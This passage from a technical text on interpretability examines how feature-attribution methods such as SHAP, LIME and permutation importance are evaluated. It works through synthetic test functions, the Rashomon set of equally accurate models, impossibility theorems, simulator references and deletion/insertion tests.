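SHAP's rankings agreed with the reference slightly better than LIME's, with average scores of 0.852 and 0.844 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and the top places in the ranking count most. The paper gives no score for a random ranking. If an input's relevance falls by one with each step down the reference ranking, a random order would average about 0.83, whether it covers only the 17 continuous inputs or all 42. Both methods may therefore be little better than chance.

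The reference contributions come from an explanation method and can be wrong. For example, if y = 3x₁ − x₂, the importance scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and both inputs equal 2, the prediction is 4. The reference contributions are then 3.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, even though x₂ lowers the output by 2. They also depend on where a scale has its zero, so switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change them. Because the delays are random within each cluster, inputs help predict the delay only by indicating which cluster a case belongs to. A method can therefore score high by matching the reference without describing the trees correctly.

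### What a few formulas leave out

The Ishigami and Friedman functions are smooth, with at most ten inputs, all continuous and independent. The flight data had 42 inputs, including categories such as airport codes. The classic test functions lack three of the conditions that, according to Palar and colleagues' survey of surrogate models, standard explanation methods often struggle with: highly correlated inputs, mixtures of variable types and systems that change over time.

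A measure can do well on a synthetic function only because the function is smooth. For example, a measure based on slopes gives all five relevant inputs of the Friedman function a positive score when applied to the formula itself. A random forest trained on the same function predicts in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the measure would give every input a score of zero. We can avoid this by comparing predictions at inputs a short distance apart, but then the scores depend on the distance chosen.

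Even a test on randomly drawn functions reveals this problem with slopes only if the generator produces stepped functions.

### Wrong about the formula, right about the model

A model can be accurate without using the inputs in the synthetic function's formula. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares of three ingredients in a mixture, so they always add up to 1, and the output is x₃. A model that computes 1 − x₁ − x₂ makes no errors and doesn't use x₃. A measure that gives x₃ a score of zero describes this model correctly, but fails a test that compares its scores with the formula.

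Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this problem for graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected points, such as molecules. Researchers often test explanations of these models by planting a pattern in the network and checking whether the explanation highlights it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways such a test can mislead. A model that has to distinguish pattern A from pattern B may detect only B and output A by default, in which case a correct explanation shouldn't highlight A. A badly trained model may not use the pattern at all. A trivial rule, such as highlighting the nearest points, may score well even though it doesn't use the model. Faber and colleagues designed three synthetic datasets to avoid these problems.

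The planted pattern can also be larger than necessary for a correct prediction. One common pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that highlights only the square may therefore be complete, although the test would count the triangle as missed. The paper proposes searching for the smallest sufficient pattern and using that as the correct answer.

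We can check which inputs a regression model uses by changing them. In the mixture example, changing x₃ while holding the other two shares fixed leaves the prediction the same, which confirms the score of zero. Carmichael and Scheirer's additive models, described earlier, avoid the problem because we can read the correct contributions from their structure. The score of zero is still misleading if we want to learn about the mixture itself. A better measure wouldn't fix this, because the fault lies in using this model to study the process.

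### Equally accurate models

Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on an input as the model's expected error after shuffling that input, divided by its expected error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error.

We can apply this to the earlier near-copy example, where y is x₁ plus noise and x₂ is a close copy of x₁. Consider all models of the form (1 − w)x₁ + wx₂:

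| w | Model | Expected squared error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.260 | 31.8 | 8.7 |
| 0 | x₁ | 0.250 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.2525 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | x₂ | 0.260 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

The four models' errors differ by at most 0.01, but their reliance on x₁ ranges from 1 to 31.8, compared with 9 for the generating function. The model 2x₁ − x₂ relies on x₁ more than the generating function does because its two large effects nearly cancel in the data, but no longer do so once we shuffle x₁.

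Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the range of reliance on an input among all well-performing models in a class. If the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the input. If the highest value is close to 1, we can drop the input with little loss of accuracy. Here the range is too wide to show whether x₁ matters in the process behind the data. The range includes the process's own reliance on the input only if some good model in the class relies on it to the same degree.

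"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" measures the range of an input's importance across all the models in a class that predict well. It applies this method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Because the formula for COMPAS was not available, the paper studies a broad class of models that predict the score from criminal records, age, race and sex. It concludes that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in the class that predicts well relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does. The range is also difficult to compute for complex models, and the paper does not solve this problem for neural networks.

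Even the best possible model can rely on inputs that have nothing to do with the output. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the output is independent of x₁, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂, which is always 0. This is the best possible prediction because the output has mean 0. Shuffling x₁ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2. That value is correct for the model, but it is not evidence that x₁ is associated with the output. Ewald and colleagues prove that nonzero permutation importance implies an association if the input is independent of the other inputs at each value of the output.

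### What an attribution can't reveal

Some explanation methods can't answer certain questions, however accurately we estimate their attributions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that explain a single prediction and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline set of reference cases. It is linear if each input to an additive model gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

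Suppose we want to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let m(x) be the amount by which x is more than 0.5 away from zero, so that m(0.8) = 0.3 and m(0.2) = 0. The average of m(x) is 0.125. Here are three models at x = 0:

| Model | Behaviour between −0.5 and 0.5 | Prediction at 0 | Average prediction | Attribution at 0 |
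|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 8m(x) | rises | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −x − 8m(x) | falls | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −8m(x) | flat | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There is only one input, so every complete method must give it an attribution of 1 in all three models. By linearity, this still holds if we add separate terms for any number of other inputs. An input with a positive attribution can therefore raise the prediction, lower it or have no local effect.

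Someone who sees only the attribution must answer the same way for all three models. If she answers "falling" with probability q, she is right about the falling model with probability q and about the rising one with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she guessed without seeing the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that no rule based only on such attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

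The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values of the input outside the neighbourhood we are asking about, as it does here with values beyond 0.5. The class of models must also be flexible enough to behave differently near the case than further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

People do interpret attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. But the attribution at x = 0 would be zero for both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, and neither function is flat.

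The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead about models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied randomly drawn polynomials and eight standard datasets, and found that these methods can fail on average too. The theorem doesn't cover every use of Shapley values. In the example, an attribution of 1 correctly measures how far the prediction is above average. The theorem also doesn't apply to Shapley effects, which divide the output's variance over all cases among the inputs.

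Bilodeau and colleagues point out that simpler methods can still answer the local question. For a very small change in the input, the slope at the case is enough. For larger changes, we can vary the input and evaluate the model at each value. In the example, predictions at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 are enough to tell the three models apart, although a model that oscillates would need more.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also shows that scoring groups of inputs together can succeed where scoring inputs individually fails.

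### Refuting without certifying

The three synthetic functions in the table are counterexamples to the claim that raising an input with a positive SHAP value always raises the prediction, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, x₂ in the Ishigami function refutes the claim that we can safely ignore an input with zero correlation. No number of successful tests could prove either claim, because the next function might be an exception.

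A good result on ten synthetic functions may not carry over to a real model, but a bad result on just one is enough to rule out a measure for a stated purpose, provided that the measure itself caused the failure. For example, LOCO's failure on products in the ten-mechanism simulation is evidence against using it with those boosted trees on 500 cases, but not against its definition.

How much the counterexample matters also depends on whether real models resemble it. An engineer whose simulator is nearly additive has little reason to reject a measure because it fails on parity. A good result is some evidence that a measure will work in the intended application if the test shares its inputs, noise and sample size. Several designs therefore replace part of the synthetic test with a real component.

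### Simulators as the reference

A physics simulator is more complicated than a textbook formula, but we can still compute exactly how it responds to its inputs. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, used a simulator of an electric arc furnace, which melts metal to make steel. The inputs included arc power and the rates of oxygen and carbon injection, and the output was the steel's carbon content. They rewrote the simulator to also compute the slope of the output for each input setting, and used these slopes as the correct answer for about 10,000 simulated batches.

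They then added noise to the inputs, trained models on the noisy data and compared five explanation methods. Methods that averaged slopes or local effects over neighbouring cases came closest to the simulator when the model was accurate. SHAP and LIME did poorly even without noise.

The scoring rule explains at least part of this gap, as Kantz and colleagues acknowledge. For each case, they multiply every method's scores by the input values, rescale the results from 0 to 1, and compare them with the simulator's slopes, processed the same way. This suits methods that return slopes, but SHAP values are contributions that already reflect the input's value, so the rule counts that value twice.

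A simple case shows the effect. Kantz and colleagues also used a formula with two inputs, both uniform between −5 and 5. With two inputs, rescaling always gives one input 0 and the other 1, so the score is the share of cases in which a method orders them correctly. Suppose the function is x₁ + x₂. Both slopes are 1, so the reference compares x₁ with x₂. The exact SHAP values are x₁ and x₂, and multiplying them by the inputs means comparing x₁² with x₂². The two orders agree only when x₁ + x₂ is positive, which is half the time, so exact SHAP values would score 0.5, no better than guessing.

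Kantz and colleagues trained models on random inputs. Most scores fell to about 0.55, but the slope-based explanations of the neural networks still reached about 0.75, with large variation, so scores in that range are weak evidence that an explanation is right. The design also requires a simulator whose slopes we can compute, and its results apply to a real furnace only as far as the simulator matches that furnace.

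### Real inputs with a designed output

We can also keep the inputs of a real dataset, with their correlations and odd distributions, and replace only the output. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) did this with twelve public datasets in *Local MDI+*. They picked a few inputs at random and computed the output from one of three formulas: a sum, a sum plus products of pairs, or a sum plus terms that switch on when both inputs of a pair are positive. In the regression tests, they added enough noise that the formula explained between 10% and 80% of the variance.

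Local MDI+ explains individual predictions of tree models by using the trees' internal splits, so it isn't model-agnostic. It was compared with a fast version of SHAP for trees, an older tree-based method, and LIME. Each method was scored on how reliably it ranked the inputs used in the synthetic formula above the others. Local MDI+ scored consistently higher across the formulas and noise levels.

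The test design favours Local MDI+ in two ways. First, all three formulas contain linear terms, and Local MDI+ fits a new model that includes a linear term for each input the trees use. Second, the scoring treats every input in the formula as relevant in every case. In a sum, an input at its average value has an exact SHAP value of zero, and the test would count that zero as a failure to find a relevant input.

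Liang and colleagues also ran a test on the real outputs, which have no designed answer. For each case, they kept the inputs that a method ranked highest, replaced the rest with their averages, trained a new forest on the altered data, and measured its accuracy on unaltered test data. When they kept 10% of the inputs, the average rank across the twelve datasets was 1.25 for Local MDI+, 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for the tree version of SHAP and 3.75 for the older method. A method can do well on this test by finding inputs that are useful for prediction, even if the original model didn't use them. For example, if two inputs are identical and the original model relied on only one, a method that keeps the other does just as well.

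For real data, experts can say which inputs should matter. In *Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance for Explainable Regression of Manufacturing Production Quality Measure*, Alfeo and Cimino (2024) asked production experts and data analysts which of ten inputs should matter for the bulkiness of tissue paper, and they chose thickness, weight and number of layers. Alfeo and Cimino report that their measure was more reliable than an established competitor on these data and on a synthetic linear dataset. But if a measure's results differ from the experts' choices, we can't tell whether the measure, the model or the experts are wrong.

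### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests need no outside answer, because they compare a ranking with the model's own behaviour. Chen and colleagues' loan test, in which they set an applicant's inputs to average values one by one, was of this kind. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the tests from image classification to regression:

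1. Choose a case and a baseline, which can be another real case or a set of typical values.
2. Order the inputs from the one that should raise the prediction most, when switched to its baseline value, to the one that should raise it least.
3. Switch the inputs in that order and record the prediction after each switch.
4. Draw a straight line from the first prediction to the last, and compute the area between the recorded curve and the line. Area above the line counts as positive, so a larger result is better.

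The deletion version uses the opposite order and rewards a curve that stays below the line.

In an additive model, each switch changes the prediction by the same amount no matter when it happens. The Shapley values equal these amounts, so ordering the inputs by Shapley value gives the largest possible area. Hama and colleagues prove that this ordering is also optimal for an increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, but that it can fail to be optimal when inputs interact.

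Switching all three inputs of f = x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 2.5x₃ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 7.5, so the straight line passes through 2.5 and 5. The Shapley values are 3 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 2.5 for x₃.

| Order of switching | Predictions after each switch | Area |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ (Shapley order) | 1, 3.5, 7.5 | −3 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 5, 7.5 | −1.5 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2.5, 3.5, 7.5 | −1.5 |
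| Average of all six orders | | −2.67 |

Switching inputs in the order of their exact Shapley values does worse here than switching them in a random order, because the Shapley order separates x₁ and x₂, and most of their effect appears only once we have switched both. A method can therefore compute its values correctly and still score low on this test.

Hama and colleagues compared six methods on neural networks for two problems, one using house values in Bangalore and the other using particle physics data from CERN. KernelSHAP had the best overall results. Integrated gradients did nearly as well and was much faster, even though the method needs predictions at values between 0 and 1 and all but two of the housing inputs were binary.

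The results also depend on the baseline. A blood sugar level of zero, for example, would be a bad baseline because no living patient has it. Switching inputs one at a time creates unrealistic combinations, so the test may favour methods that evaluate the model at the same kind of points, such as SHAP with marginal sampling. Because the test uses only the model's predictions, a ranking can score very well even when the model has learned the wrong relationship.

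### Influence on a model and influence in the world

None of these tests on a fitted model shows the effect of changing an input in reality. A bank's model may predict a lower risk of default for applicants with higher credit scores. An insertion test can confirm that raising an applicant's recorded score would lower her predicted risk. Whether she would then be more likely to repay the loan depends on how she raised her score, which the test does not measure.

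In most synthetic tests, changing an input to the formula is the same as intervening in the process that generates the data. With real data, changing an input to the model can differ from intervening in the process, because inputs affect each other and share causes that nobody recorded.

For example, Kantz and colleagues recorded properties of the melt, such as its temperature, as well as the furnace settings. Suppose that arc power affected the carbon content only by heating the metal. A model given the temperature could then predict the carbon content perfectly without using the power setting. An exact measure of influence on that model would give power a score of zero, but an operator would be wrong to conclude that turning up the power has no effect on the steel.
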